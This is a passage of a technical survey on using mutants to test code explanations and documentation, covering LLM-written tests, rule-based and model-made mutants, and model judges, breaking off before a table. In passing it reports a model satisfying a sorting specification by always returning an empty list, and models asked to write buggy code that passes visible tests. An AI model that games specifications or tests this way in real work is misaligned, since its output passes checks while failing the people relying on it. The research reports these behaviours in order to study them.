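Zhao and colleagues took 318 faulty methods from Java projects, each with its later correction, and had 11 language models write tests. A model that sees faulty code may mistake the fault for the intended behaviour and write a test that requires it. They call a test *misguided* if it passes on the faulty version and fails on the corrected one, and *effective* if it does the reverse.

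They then asked each model to write a docstring, a description that accompanies a function, and to generate tests from the docstring without seeing the code. They warned the model that the code might be faulty and asked it to describe the code's intention as well as its functionality. In an improved prompt, they also told the model to look first for logical mistakes and missing checks, and to describe a corrected version. The table gives the average number of tests of each kind per model, where a model tested both with and without extended reasoning counts as two.

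| What the model saw when writing tests | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 138 | 104 |
| Faulty code and docstring | 146 | 122 |
| Docstring only | 113 | 187 |
| Docstring only, improved prompt | 87 | 230 |
| Neither code nor docstring | 64 | 95 |
| Corrected code | 16 | 304 |

Adding a docstring to the faulty code helped very little, so the code had to be removed. Removing it without supplying a docstring did not solve the problem either, because the model then had to guess the method's purpose.

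One faulty method inserted text into a web page without escaping it. Escaping converts special characters so that a browser does not treat them as commands. The docstring from the improved prompt incorrectly described the method as escaping the text, but the model wrote five effective tests from it. The model wrote three misguided tests and no effective ones from the simpler prompt's docstring.

Two people checked the docstrings that two of the models wrote with the improved prompt. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 318 docstrings, 198 described the corrected behaviour, 48 repeated the fault and 72 did neither. All 198 would fail the truth check, but 80 of the 100 faulty methods that Gemini's tests exposed had one of these docstrings. Qwen3-Coder-Plus's docstrings described the corrected behaviour in 151 cases and repeated the fault in 66.

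The improved prompt led the model to guess at intentions, and the share of tests that failed on both versions because they required behaviour that neither had rose from about 16% to 18%. A docstring that guesses at intentions is also safe only if someone tests the code against it. A programmer who read the docstring about escaping as ordinary documentation might pass the method untrusted text, believing the method would escape it.

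Whether a description of a program's actual behaviour helps a reader find a bug depends on whether the reader knows what the program was meant to do. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) examined bugs in code that models had written to users' requests. Where a description of the code's behaviour made the bug visible, users could easily judge 85.9% to 90.5% of the cases from the problematic line and a few lines around it. These users knew what they had asked for, so they could compare a faithful description with it.

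An automatic repair tool may have no such knowledge. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that models repaired programs no better, and sometimes slightly worse, when they were also given comments generated from the faulty code. The comments described the faulty behavior as if it were correct.

An explanation can also give both the behaviour and the likely intention, provided it distinguishes them. "Returns the earliest position of the smallest value, although the name suggests the largest" is true of m2 and alerts the reader to a possible bug. An evaluator can check the behaviour by running the code, but needs a specification, a test or the programmer's word to find out whether the programmer wanted the largest value.

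## Mutants made by fixed rules and by language models

Traditional tools make mutants with fixed rules, while newer ones ask a language model to write a bug. The two methods produce different changes, so the same explanation can have a good rejection rate on one set of mutants and a poor one on the other.

### Changing code by rule

A rule-based tool usually parses the program into a syntax tree, which breaks the code down into its nested parts, and applies each mutation operator wherever it finds a matching part. The classical operators can be shown on `index_of_max` and on a function that decides whether a year is a leap year:

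```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The `%` operator gives the remainder of a division, so a year counts as a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400.

| Operator | Original code | Mutant | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | `year % 4` | `year * 4` | only the year 0 is a leap year |
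| Relational | `xs[i] > xs[best]` | `xs[i] >= xs[best]` | ties go to the last position |
| Literal | `range(1, len(xs))` | `range(2, len(xs))` | the number at position 1 is ignored |
| Statement deletion | `best = i` | `pass` (do nothing) | the result is always 0 |

Fixed rules change code without regard to what the program is for. Degiovanni and Papadakis (2022) objected that they often produce code no competent programmer would write, and that such code tends to crash or loop forever. Their tool, μBERT, was an early attempt to get more natural mutants from a language model. It hides one token (a name, number or sign) at a time and has CodeBERT, a small model trained on about 6.4 million programs, predict the five most likely tokens for the gap. Each prediction that differs from the original and compiles becomes a mutant.

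In a Java version of the leap-year function, hiding the `%` in `year % 4` gave two mutants, `year / 4` and `year - 4`. Neither treats any modern year as a leap year, so almost any explanation rules them out. Hiding the 4 gave four mutants, with 100, 400, 10 and 2 in its place. The mutants with 100 and 400 behave identically because both accept only years divisible by 400, so an evaluator should keep just one.

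Degiovanni and Papadakis chose tests that killed μBERT's mutants, and these tests exposed 27 of 40 real bugs. Tests chosen with the rule-based tool PiTest exposed 26, but PiTest made more than four times as many mutants.

They also examined six developer-written assertions about four methods. An automatic tool had discarded them because they killed no mutants, but some of μBERT's mutants helped to keep such assertions. For example, μBERT can change `children.add(c)` to `children.remove(c)`, which contradicts any statement that the method adds a child. A true and useful explanation can likewise look empty if none of the mutants changes what it describes.

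### Asking a model for a bug

A current language model can write the whole mutant from a prompt. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) asked models for a subtle, realistic logic bug that showed up on valid inputs. The model had to keep the function's name and inputs, avoid obvious crashes and leave most of the code unchanged.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, gave a language model a Java method and six examples of real bugs with their corrections, and asked for one mutant per line of code. They compared this prompt, called LLMut, with older mutant generators on 851 real bugs, mutating the corrected version of each program. A mutant is *coupled* with a bug if at least one test that reveals the bug also kills the mutant. A bug counted as detected if at least one mutant was coupled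 with it.

| Generator | Mutants that compile | Exact duplicates | Real bugs detected | Coupled mutants | Seconds per mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT (rules) | 100% | 0% | 40.1% | 23.5% | 0.02 |
| Major (rules) | 97% | 0% | 66.9% | 38.9% | 0.08 |
| μBERT | 26.5% | 1.7% | 60.5% | 47.3% | 2.34 |
| LLMut with GPT-4o | 76.4% | 7.8% | 89.9% | 50.6% | 1.31 |
| LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 | 77.6% | 7.5% | 91.1% | 50.8% | 2.57 |

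The large models produced more realistic mutants but also more useless ones, including slightly more equivalent mutants. The number of mutants cannot explain the large models' advantage, since PIT made about ten times as many as LLMut and detected the fewest bugs in this table.

Memorization could explain some of the language models' advantage, because many of the bugs were old enough to be in the training data. However, 246 of the bugs came from programming contests held after GPT-4o's training data ended. GPT-4o's mutants detected 85% of these, compared with 56% for Major's.

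An evaluator can discard mutants that do not compile, but this may leave a skewed set. About 40% of the compilation failures in the GPT and DeepSeek models' output occurred where the code called a method or referred to a variable or part of an object. In a sample of failures from the GPT models, the most common error was a call to a method that did not exist. Discarding these mutants leaves fewer to test an explanation's claims about how one part of a program uses another.

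These models are now old, and in at least one later comparison the gap in validity reversed. Kiele and colleagues used the rule-based tool mutmut on 164 short Python programs, and 1,063 of its 2,841 mutants failed to compile or ran out of time. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one mutant for each program, and all 164 were valid. On a second collection, 1,516 of mutmut's 3,427 mutants were invalid, compared with 10 of Gemini's 378.

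Gemini's mutants were less subtle than requested. On the first collection, 143 of the 164 failed at least one of the program's basic tests, which the model had not seen. Mutants that fail on such ordinary inputs are likely to be easy to reject using an explanation too.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, tried to improve the mutants. Their system, SMART, splits a method into chunks and retrieves similar real bugs from a collection of 130,000 to use as examples. It also fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on 13,760 mutants coupled with real bugs. One of the resulting mutants changed `dataset.getRowCount()` to `dataset.getColumnCount()`. A standard rule for arithmetic or comparison signs would not produce this change, but an explanation of the method might well say whether it counts rows or columns.

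| Measure, averaged over models and bugs | LLMut | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Requested mutants that the model returned | 42.89% | 65.6% |
| Mutants that were not duplicates | 87.38% | 95.62% |
| Mutants that compiled | 88.85% | 90.21% |
| Real-bug detection | 57.86% | 92.61% |
| Coupled mutants | 53.12% | 54.94% |

Real-bug detection rose so much partly because SMART produced more mutants. With the older prompt, GPT-4o returned only 14% of the mutants requested on one collection of bugs and 6% on the other, so many bugs had few mutants or none. The share of coupled mutants, which does not depend directly on how many there are, rose by less than two percentage points. SMART therefore seems to help mainly by producing enough distinct mutants for each method, and much less by making each one more realistic.

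Resemblance to real bugs is only an indirect guide to how useful a mutant is for testing explanations. A mutant is useful here if it represents something a reader might wrongly believe about the program, and none of these studies measured that. Programmers and readers may make the same mistake, such as confusing rows with columns, but readers can also be misled about code that programmers rarely get wrong.

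### Testing statements about code with both kinds

More direct evidence comes from formal postconditions, which specify what must hold after a method has run. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, collected 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects and made about 24 mutants of each. They made some with the rules used by mutmut and PIT. For the others, they hid a condition, a loop header or a method call and asked GPT-4o-mini for a faulty replacement.

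Five language models then wrote postconditions for each method. A set of postconditions was *correct* if it held whenever the original method ran in its tests, and *complete* if it was correct and every mutant violated it. The table gives the share of complete sets for three of the models, first with all the mutants and then with one kind removed.

| Model | All mutants | Without model-made mutants | Without rule-based mutants |
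|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.2551 | 0.3094 | 0.2773 |
| Claude-4.5 | 0.2068 | 0.2944 | 0.2289 |
| LLaMA-4 | 0.0944 | 0.1046 | 0.1281 |

A complete set has to reject every mutant, so removing mutants can never lower this score, and a rise could simply come from having fewer of them. When Zhang and Zhai kept a random tenth of all the mutants, Claude-4.5 scored 0.298 and LLaMA-4 scored 0.129. Removing only the model-made mutants raised Claude-4.5's score by almost as much, and removing only the rule-based ones did the same for LLaMA-4. The two kinds cannot each make up nine tenths of the mutants, so the smaller number of mutants cannot explain both rises.

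Zhang and Zhai also tested the sets that rejected every mutant of one kind against mutants of the other kind. Depending on the programming language and on what Claude-4.5 had seen of the method, 15% to 25% of its sets that rejected all the rule-based mutants missed at least one model-made mutant. Of its sets that rejected all the model-made mutants, 5% to 21% missed at least one rule-based mutant, so neither kind can replace the other.

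Individual rules mattered much less. Leaving out any one of the 11 rules for each language changed the average score by at most 0.0063.

These figures concern formal postconditions and may not apply to English explanations. A postcondition has to spell out the relation between input and output, whereas an English explanation can name a familiar one. For example, one of the methods calculates the distance between two points. Claude-4.5's postconditions required the result to be never negative, and zero exactly when the points are the same. A mutant that starts the sum of squares at 1 instead of 0 also meets these conditions for any two different points. The sentence "Returns the straight-line distance between the points" rules out that mutant without mentioning the sum or its starting value.

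### The bias in each kind

The choice of mutants does not affect the score of an explanation that fully determines a program's behaviour. But most explanations of longer programs are partial, and the choice of mutants can affect which of them scores higher.

A fixed rule for changing literals might produce three mutants of `is_leap_year` by replacing the 4 with 2, 5 or 10. A language model asked for a realistic bug might instead omit special cases. It could keep only `year % 4 == 0`, which makes 1900 a leap year, or drop the last condition, so that 2000 is no longer one.

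| Explanation | Rejected when the 4 changes | Rejected when a special case is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Returns true only for years divisible by 4" | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| "Of the years divisible by 100, returns true for exactly those divisible by 400" | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

Both explanations are true. With all five mutants, the first scores higher, with three rejections to two. If the evaluator had changed the 4 only to 5, the second would score higher, with two rejections to one.

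Rule-based mutants thus tend to favour explanations that mention the operators and constants in the code. A writer who knows the rules can raise the score by listing every comparison and number, even if the result is tedious to read. Model-made mutants favour explanations that mention the kinds of bugs models generate, such as a forgotten exception or a confusion of rows and columns. Kiele and colleagues' prompt asked for bugs that fail on edge cases or uncommon inputs, which would favour explanations that cover unusual cases even where a reader mainly needs to know the code's purpose. If the same model writes both the explanation and the mutants, both may omit the same possibilities, which would make the score too high.

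Fixed rules and language models differ in degree. A rule that replaces a condition with `True` or `False` can also remove either special case from `is_leap_year`, and models make many simple changes. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' comparison, literals were the most common new element in GPT-4o's mutants, at 45%, often because the model made a change such as replacing `a > b` with `true`. But DeepSeek-V3's mutants introduced 49 kinds of code element, compared with two for Major, so they could contradict a wider range of claims.

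An evaluator can also choose what a model's mutants are about. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes ACH, a system at Meta that generates a small number of mutants about a specific concern. This lets the evaluator, rather than the model, decide what matters, which is an improvement if the evaluator knows what readers will use the explanation for. Another approach is to derive mutants from the explanation's wording.

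### Crashes and the number of mutants

Some mutants differ from the original only by crashing. If the loop in `index_of_max` runs one position too far, the function tries to read past the end of the list and crashes every time. Any explanation that says the function returns something is false of this mutant. Adding this mutant to the four scored earlier raises the rate for "Returns a position in the list" from 25% to 40%, although the explanation is as vague as before.

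Contrary to what Degiovanni and Papadakis expected, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) found in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* that language models produced more of these crashes than rules did in one large system. They put faults into OpenStack, software that runs cloud computing services. In Nova, the part that manages virtual machines, 28.6% of DeepSeek-Coder's faults and 22.7% of Qwen2.5-Coder's prevented a service from starting, compared with 4.3% of the rule-based ones. The rule-based faults more often caused silent failures, in which an operation reported success but left something unusable (30.4%, compared with 9.5% for DeepSeek-Coder and 18.2% for Qwen2.5-Coder).

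De Rosa and colleagues suggest that the rules usually changed one expression and let the program continue, while the models often rewrote more of the code. The evidence is limited because each percentage comes from 21 to 23 faults and both models are old. No fault from any of the three sources caused such a crash in Cinder, a storage service the study also tested.

Mutants that fail silently are more useful for testing explanations because they still return an output that the explanation can get wrong. Zhang and Zhai discarded mutants that threw an error in normal use, and evaluators of explanations should do the same. But a mutant that crashes only on certain inputs is worth keeping. If a function returns 0 for an empty list and its mutant crashes on one, an explanation distinguishes the two only if it covers the empty list.

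An all-or-nothing score such as completeness tends to rise as the number of mutants falls. Claude-4.5's completeness was 0.207 with all of Zhang and Zhai's mutants, 0.212 with 80% of them, and 0.298 with a random tenth. Comparing completeness across programs would therefore require similar numbers of mutants for each. A rejection rate from a random sample doesn't tend to rise with fewer mutants, although it becomes less certain.

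Language models take longer than fixed rules to produce mutants. Kiele and colleagues needed about 2.4 seconds per mutant with mutmut and 16 to 30 seconds with GPT-5.1 Codex Mini. The extra time matters less for explanations than for tests, because a person judging each mutant will probably take longer than the model took to write it. It makes sense to use the limited judgements on mutants that are valid, distinct and do more than crash the program.

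Fixed rules can generate many more mutants than language models, so rule-based mutants would dominate a pooled rejection rate. It is better to sample a fixed number of mutants, such as ten of each kind per function, and report a separate rejection rate for each kind. If an explanation rejects nine of ten rule-based mutants but only four of ten model-made ones, the 65% average hides the weakness that the writer needs to fix.

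## Mutants aimed at what an explanation leaves unsaid

Mutation rules and bug-writing prompts start from the code, so it is partly luck whether any of their mutants exposes what a particular explanation leaves out. An evaluator can instead start from the explanation and build mutants around its claims. A *claim-breaking* mutant makes one of the claims false. A *claim-satisfying* mutant keeps every claim true but behaves differently from the original code. For the explanation "Returns the position of a largest value", mutant m2 is claim-breaking because it returns the position of the smallest value. Mutant m1 is claim-satisfying because it returns the position of a largest value, though it picks the last one instead of the first.

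A claim-breaking mutant is designed to contradict the explanation, so the contradiction doesn't count in the explanation's favor. Such mutants are useful for testing a judge, who should always say that the explanation is false for the mutant. Trying to build them also helps find empty claims, which no acceptable program could break.

A single mutant that satisfies every claim in an explanation proves that the explanation is incomplete. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gives the example of a formal specification meant to describe sorting a list and removing duplicates. It required the result to be in order, and to contain a value if and only if that value was in the input and appeared once in the result. A language model satisfied it with a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list is in order, and no value appears in it even once, so both conditions hold.

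### Searching for a wrong fit

An evaluator can search for claim-satisfying mutants with a simple loop:

1. Give a person or a language model the explanation and the function's inputs, but not the code, and ask for a program that fits.
2. Run the new program and the original on the same valid inputs.
3. If the outputs differ on some input, check that the explanation allows the new program's output. If it does, keep the program as a wrong fit and the input as proof of the gap.
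4. Otherwise, ask for another program, up to a set number of attempts.

The check in step 3 is necessary because the new program may differ simply because its writer made a mistake.

Suppose the explanation of `index_of_max` is "Returns the index of the largest element". Two attempts might look like this:

```python
def attempt_1(xs):
    return xs.index(max(xs))

def attempt_2(xs):
    return max(range(len(xs)), key=lambda i: (xs[i], i))
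```

The first attempt returns the earliest position of the largest value, so it matches the original on every non-empty list. The second returns the later position when values tie, so it behaves exactly like m1. For 3, 7, 7, 2 the original returns 1 and the second attempt returns 2, and both are the index of a 7. A strict reader might object that "the largest element" assumes there is only one, but then the explanation doesn't cover ties, which is the same gap. If the writer changes the explanation to "Returns the earliest index of the largest element", no gap remains. On an empty list the original returns 0 and the first attempt crashes, but the evaluator should leave that input out because the function is only meant for non-empty lists.

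*Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (Eghbali, Liu and Pradel, 2026) uses a similar loop to revise documentation until a model can regenerate the code from it.

Repeated attempts can all miss a gap if the writer always reads the explanation in the same way. In *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) sample programs from a description and group those that behave alike. Several groups suggest several readings, and *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) also recommends treating strong divergence between programs as a warning. But a description can be ambiguous even when all the programs behave alike. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, the description asked for a program that deletes "repeating" connections, which could mean every copy of a repeated connection or only the copies after the first.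 All 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote kept the first copy, although an example in the description showed that every copy should be deleted. If the original program had also kept the first copy, a search with these 20 programs would have found no gap.

The evaluator can avoid this by showing the model the original code and asking for a program that fits the explanation but behaves differently. The closest measurements come from work that used tests instead of explanations. Kiele and colleagues showed models a function with its basic tests and asked for a buggy version that would pass all of them. A mutant succeeded if it passed those tests and failed at least one in a much larger hidden set.

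| How the mutants were made | Success on first collection | Success on second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Model saw the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| Model did not see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Fixed rules (mutmut) | 4.4% | 5.7% |

Telling the model to get past the tests may matter as much as including the tests in the prompt. Kiele and colleagues note that one version of the older LLMut prompt included the tests without that instruction and did slightly worse than the version without tests.

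When an aimed search finds a wrong program that fits the explanation, the fit may depend on a reading that nobody would adopt unprompted. A wrong program written from the explanation alone is better evidence that the wording can mislead, because a reader, even if only a model, did read it that way.

The way an evaluator repeats the search also affects how many gaps it finds. *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (Agrawal, 2026) removed a requirement from the formal contract of each of 12 small programs written for Verus, a verifier for Rust. Four models then looked for wrong programs that met the weakened contracts. With three fresh attempts per search, they found one in 59.0% of 144 searches. When they instead revised their previous attempt after seeing whether it compiled, verified and passed tests, they succeeded in only 27.1%. Revising without any real feedback gave 49.3%, so most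 of the drop came from the feedback, which may have steered the models towards correct programs. The effect did not recur in tests with Dafny or with Lean, another language for machine-checked proofs. Every contract had a gap by design, so even fresh attempts missed the gap in about two-fifths of searches.

### Changing the description

Researchers have built both kinds of mutant to improve test suites. In *Intent-Based Mutation Testing*, Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis (2025) started from descriptions of 29 short Java problems. They hid one word at a time and had BERT, an early language model, fill the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo then wrote a program from the altered description.

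One description specified a list in which the values at even positions are sorted and the others stay where they are. With one "even" changed to "odd", GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a program that sorts the values at odd positions. If the original description is the explanation under test, that program is a claim-breaking mutant. Hamidi and colleagues also generated ten programs from each unaltered description. Any that met the description but behaved differently from the original program would be claim-satisfying mutants, although a program can also differ because the model implemented the description incorrectly.

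Of the 2,144 compiled programs generated from altered descriptions, 620 (about 29%) passed every test, so those alterations had no detectable effect on behaviour. An evaluator could use this method to look for words that add nothing to an explanation. However, some programs may have passed because the model recovered the intended meaning despite the altered word.

Of the 235 programs generated from unaltered descriptions that compiled, 211 failed a test. But the researchers kept only problems for which every method had produced at least five detectable mutants, and GPT-3.5-turbo was weak at programming by current standards, so this result does not show that nearly all descriptions are vague.

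Hamidi and colleagues compared intent-based mutants, which are programs produced from altered descriptions, with "traditional" ones from μBERT, which doesn't rely on fixed rules. They found that 55% of the intent-based mutants were not subsumed by the traditional ones, so tests that kill the traditional mutants can miss them. The intent-based mutants differed from the original program by about 69 tokens on average, compared with 1.3 for μBERT's. The researchers also pooled all the mutants and removed the subsumed ones. Tests chosen to kill μBERT's mutants killed 77% of the rest, and tests chosen to kill the intent-based mutants killed 81.7%, so neither kind was enough by itself.

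### From code to a description and back

Intent-based mutation needs a description, which most functions lack. In *Round-Trip Mutation Testing*, Hamidi and colleagues had a model write the description and then a program from it. They used GPT-4o-mini for both steps on 40 faulty methods from five Python projects, with ten mutants per method. They used a broad prompt to request the method's overall purpose and a precise one to request implementation details and specific behaviour. In two further versions, the model also changed words in the description before writing the program. The table leaves out the few mutants with invalid syntax.

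| Source of mutants | Survived the tests | Crashed | Ran and were killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad description | 0.25% | 28.74% | 70.75% |
| Precise description | 2.00% | 32.75% | 65.50% |
| Broad description, words changed | 0.00% | 33.00% | 66.50% |
| Precise description, words changed | 1.50% | 47.75% | 50.50% |
| Fixed rules | 17.93% | 10.05% | 72.01% |

Asking for precise descriptions helped very little. Eight of the 400 programs based on them behaved like the original in every test, compared with one of the 400 based on broad descriptions.

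The crashes reveal little about the descriptions. Functions in real projects depend on other code, and Hamidi and colleagues suspect that the model had too little information about it. When a program runs but gives a different output, the evaluator can find the cause by comparing both outputs with the description. The description of the function that turns text into a comment was vague because it did not name the punctuation marks, so both programs fit it. If it had named the right marks and the new program had checked for others, the mistake would have been in the new program. If it had named the wrong marks, the description would have been false and should have failed the truth check.

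Many mutants of the same method also went wrong in similar ways. Among those that ran, only 24.3% from precise descriptions and 31.9% from broad ones were killed by a unique set of tests, compared with 45.75% of the rule-based mutants. Generating more programs this way is therefore likely to repeat known gaps.

The same pattern appeared when Hamidi and colleagues used the mutants to choose tests. With only four tests, those chosen using round-trip mutants detected about 4.3 times as many faults as those chosen using rule-based mutants. But as more tests were added, the detection rate levelled off at 44.6% with round-trip mutants and eventually reached 74.5% with rule-based ones. Regenerated programs may likewise quickly reveal the main gaps in an explanation, and rule-based mutants could be added for wider coverage.

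### Checking documentation sentence by sentence

Jiang and colleagues use claim-breaking alternatives to find out whether a true sentence adds anything to a function's interface, meaning the inputs it accepts and the type of result it declares. They call this property *attribution*. Let f be the function, C the set of all functions that satisfy its interface, and φ a statement that is true of f. Then define

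W(φ) = {(g, v) : g ∈ C and φ is false of g on input v}

The statement is attributable if W(φ) is not empty. Each pair in W(φ) is a *witness*, made up of an alternative function and an input on which the statement fails.

This is a minimum standard. If `index_of_max` is declared to return a valid position, a function that always returns 0 has the same interface, but "Returns the position of a largest value" is false of that function for the list 3, 7. The statement is therefore attributable, even though it doesn't specify which position is returned when several values tie for largest.

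Jiang and colleagues give an example of an ACL2 function that encodes a list of characters in Base64, a text format for data. Saying that the function returns a character list only repeats its interface. But the statement that it returns an empty list when given an empty list is attributable, because it would be false of a function that has the same interface but always returns a one-character list.

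ACL2 can sometimes prove that a statement adds nothing, which no finite set of alternatives can do. The checker replaces the function with a symbol constrained only by its declared result type. If ACL2 can still prove the statement, it holds for every function with that interface. If not, the checker uses ACL2 to prove the statement for the original function and then tries up to 16 alternatives. These return a constant or build a result from the inputs, and ACL2 must prove that each one satisfies the interface.

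Jiang and colleagues built a documentation tool called DocAuth around this check. A language model proposes formal properties of a function, and DocAuth keeps the attributable ones. A model turns each into an English sentence, and a separate call translates the sentence back into formal notation without seeing the original property. DocAuth publishes the sentence only if the recovered property also passes. This second check catches sentences that lose the important part in translation, such as "The encoded result is a character list".

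The experiment compared DocAuth with five other methods on 150 functions. The baseline wrote sentences directly from the code, while truth checking used only properties that ACL2 had proved. Two more methods added a model as judge, one to the baseline and the other to truth checking. Mutation filtering kept only true properties that became false after at least one small edit to the function's code. Three models wrote up to four sentences per function, and Claude Sonnet 5 then translated every published sentence into a formal property for a final check.

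| Method | Sentences published | Confirmed attributable | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,724 | 857 | 49.7% |
| Baseline and model judge | 1,369 | 738 | 53.9% |
| Truth checking | 1,301 | 1,078 | 82.9% |
| Truth checking and model judge | 1,113 | 941 | 84.5% |
| Mutation filtering | 927 | 853 | 92.0% |
| DocAuth | 1,238 | 1,172 | 94.7% |

False and undecided sentences count as failures here, so the baseline's low rate doesn't mean half its sentences were empty. The largest gain came from checking truth. Adding a model judge to truth checking raised the rate by a statistically insignificant 1.6 points and lost 137 good sentences. The comparison somewhat favors DocAuth because the final assessment uses the same checker that DocAuth uses to select sentences.

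Mutation filtering came close to DocAuth's rate but produced 319 fewer confirmed sentences. Its alternatives are small edits to the function's code, which often leave the behaviour in question unchanged. The edits broke only 60.4% of the properties that DocAuth's checker had found attributable. Alternatives based on the interface can differ from the original in every respect, so they break many more of these properties.

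Interface-drawn alternatives are therefore the better choice for publishing documentation, where the question is whether a sentence is informative at all. They are too easy to reject when the question is how much a sentence leaves unspecified. A function that always returns 0 shows that "Returns the position of a largest value" is informative, but m1, a small edit to the code, shows what the sentence omits.

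The final assessment also depended on whether the assessing model was given the code. DocAuth's rate fell from 94.7% to 75.7% when the model had only the interface. A judge with access to the code may fill in what a sentence leaves out and so overlook a mismatch.

Empty statements may also persist as models improve. The share of proposed properties that were false fell from 39.7% for Qwen2.5-7B to 2.0% for GPT-5.6-terra, but the share that were provably empty fell only from 8.5% to 5.3%. These percentages leave out the 34% to 56% of properties, depending on their source, that the checker could not resolve. The experiment covered only ACL2 functions without mutable state, and Jiang and colleagues did not test whether developers found attributable sentences more useful.

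### Comparing explanations that faced different mutants

The main objection to targeted mutants is that each explanation is tested on different mutants, made specifically for it, so a difference in scores may reflect the mutants and not the explanations. The rejection rate cannot resolve this, because the evaluator chooses mutants by whether they satisfy the explanation's claims. The rate is therefore always 0% on claim-satisfying mutants and 100% on claim-breaking ones.

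In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured a related problem in language tests. They used 18 models in turn to filter out easy questions, then compared models' scores on the rest. Stronger filters generally lowered scores, but the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. On one test, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. Filtering lowered scores most for models built from the same base as the filter, and it tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed.

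A search for wrong mutants that still fit the explanation could also favour disputed cases, such as whether "the largest element" covers ties, and may turn up irrelevant mutants. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which generates faulty patches that pass existing tests, has a model discard those unrelated to the original issue. But a model that searches for gaps in its own explanation may share the assumptions that caused them and so be too lenient, which would be the reverse of what Phang and colleagues found.

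One remedy is to pool the mutants found for every explanation of a function and judge each explanation on all of them. For example, if a search against "Returns the position of a largest value" finds m1, and a search against "Returns 0 if all the numbers are equal" finds m2 and a function that always returns 0, both explanations are judged on all three mutants.

| Explanation | m1 | m2 | Always returns 0 | Rejection rate |
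|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Returns the position of a largest value" | true | false | false | 2 of 3 |
| "Returns 0 if all the numbers are equal" | false | true | true | 1 of 3 |

The rates are now comparable, but they depend on which explanations contributed to the pool. Suppose a search against a third explanation, "Returns a position in the list", adds a function that always returns the last position. Both original explanations rule it out, so their rates rise to 3 of 4 and 2 of 4. The evaluator should therefore fix the pool before scoring and rescore every explanation if the pool changes. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for formal specifications of 500 software fixes. Auditing models write correct and faulty programs and label each with the verdict it should receive. The researchers publish these programs so that others can repeat the checks.

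Another remedy is to fix the search budget, using the same model, prompt, inputs and number of attempts for every explanation, because all of these affect the result. In Agrawal's experiment, one attempt exposed the gap in 26.4% of searches and three attempts in 59.0%, so contracts would have looked much better after only one attempt. With three attempts, the rate ranged from 50.0% to 69.4% depending on the model, with Qwen3-Coder-480B lowest and Claude Sonnet 5 highest. A fixed budget makes explanations comparable only for that particular search.

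The evaluator can also report how much effort it took to find the first wrong fit, or how many attempts failed. If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success per attempt is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or about 14% for 20 attempts. This limit applies only to the model and prompt in question, as DeepSeek-V3's 20 identical readings show. The effort is still worth reporting, because a short search can be very misleading. After Jiang and colleagues' checker had tried one alternative, 690 of GPT-5.6-terra's properties had no witness. After two alternatives the number was 324, and after 16 it was 63 and still falling.

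A shared pool is best for ranking explanations because they are all tested against the same mutants. For improving a single explanation, comparability matters less than finding a wrong program that fits it. For example, a report that the second of 20 attempts returned 2 instead of 1 for the list 3, 7, 7, 2 shows the writer what to add.

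## Asking a model whether an explanation fits a mutant

The examples so far assume that the judge is always right. A person can judge five mutants of `index_of_max` correctly, but an evaluator with hundreds of explanations and a dozen mutants for each will usually use a language model instead. The simplest way is to give the model the explanation and one program, and ask for a yes-or-no answer on whether the explanation is true of that program.

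If the model calls an explanation false when it is true of the mutant, the evaluator misses a wrong fit and the score is too high. The opposite mistake makes the evaluator record a wrong fit that does not exist, so the score is too low.

### One digit for an answer

Li and Shin were the first to test models directly on this question, using a method they call mutation-based consistency testing. They used four mutation operators to make 38,018 mutants of programs in six languages, then drew 100 at random for each combination of language and operator, or 2,400 in total. The model had to reply with only a 1 if the code matched the description or a 2 if it did not.

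GPT-4 detected more than 80% of the mutants from each mutation operator. It did best on changed arithmetic signs (90.3%) and worst on changed comparison signs (81.5%), the kind of change that produces m1 and m2. GPT-3.5 detected only about 33% on average, but its average rose to about 85% when Li and Shin added one worked example to the prompt.

However, the worked example showed a faulty program, for which the correct answer was 2. Some of the improvement may have come from the model becoming more likely to answer 2, which is correct for every mutant. This cannot be detected from the score, which leaves out the original programs that the model wrongly rejects.

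The prompt also told the model to answer 1 only if the code matched the description completely, without even a minor inconsistency. Under that rule, a model could reasonably reject "Returns a position in the list", because `index_of_max` does something much more specific. A prompt for judging explanations has to say that leaving something out does not make an explanation false.

Both models are long superseded, and newer ones can reason before they answer. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) found that models judge code much better when they reason first. Models that did not, including Claude 3.5, scored below 60% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons first, beat a judge with 70 billion parameters.

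### Judges that reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured both kinds of mistake. They took more than 700 programming tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and paired each with a correct program and a buggy one. They then asked five models whether each program met the written requirement. The plain prompt required only a yes or no answer, a second also required a reason, and a third required both a reason and a corrected program. The table gives the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected.

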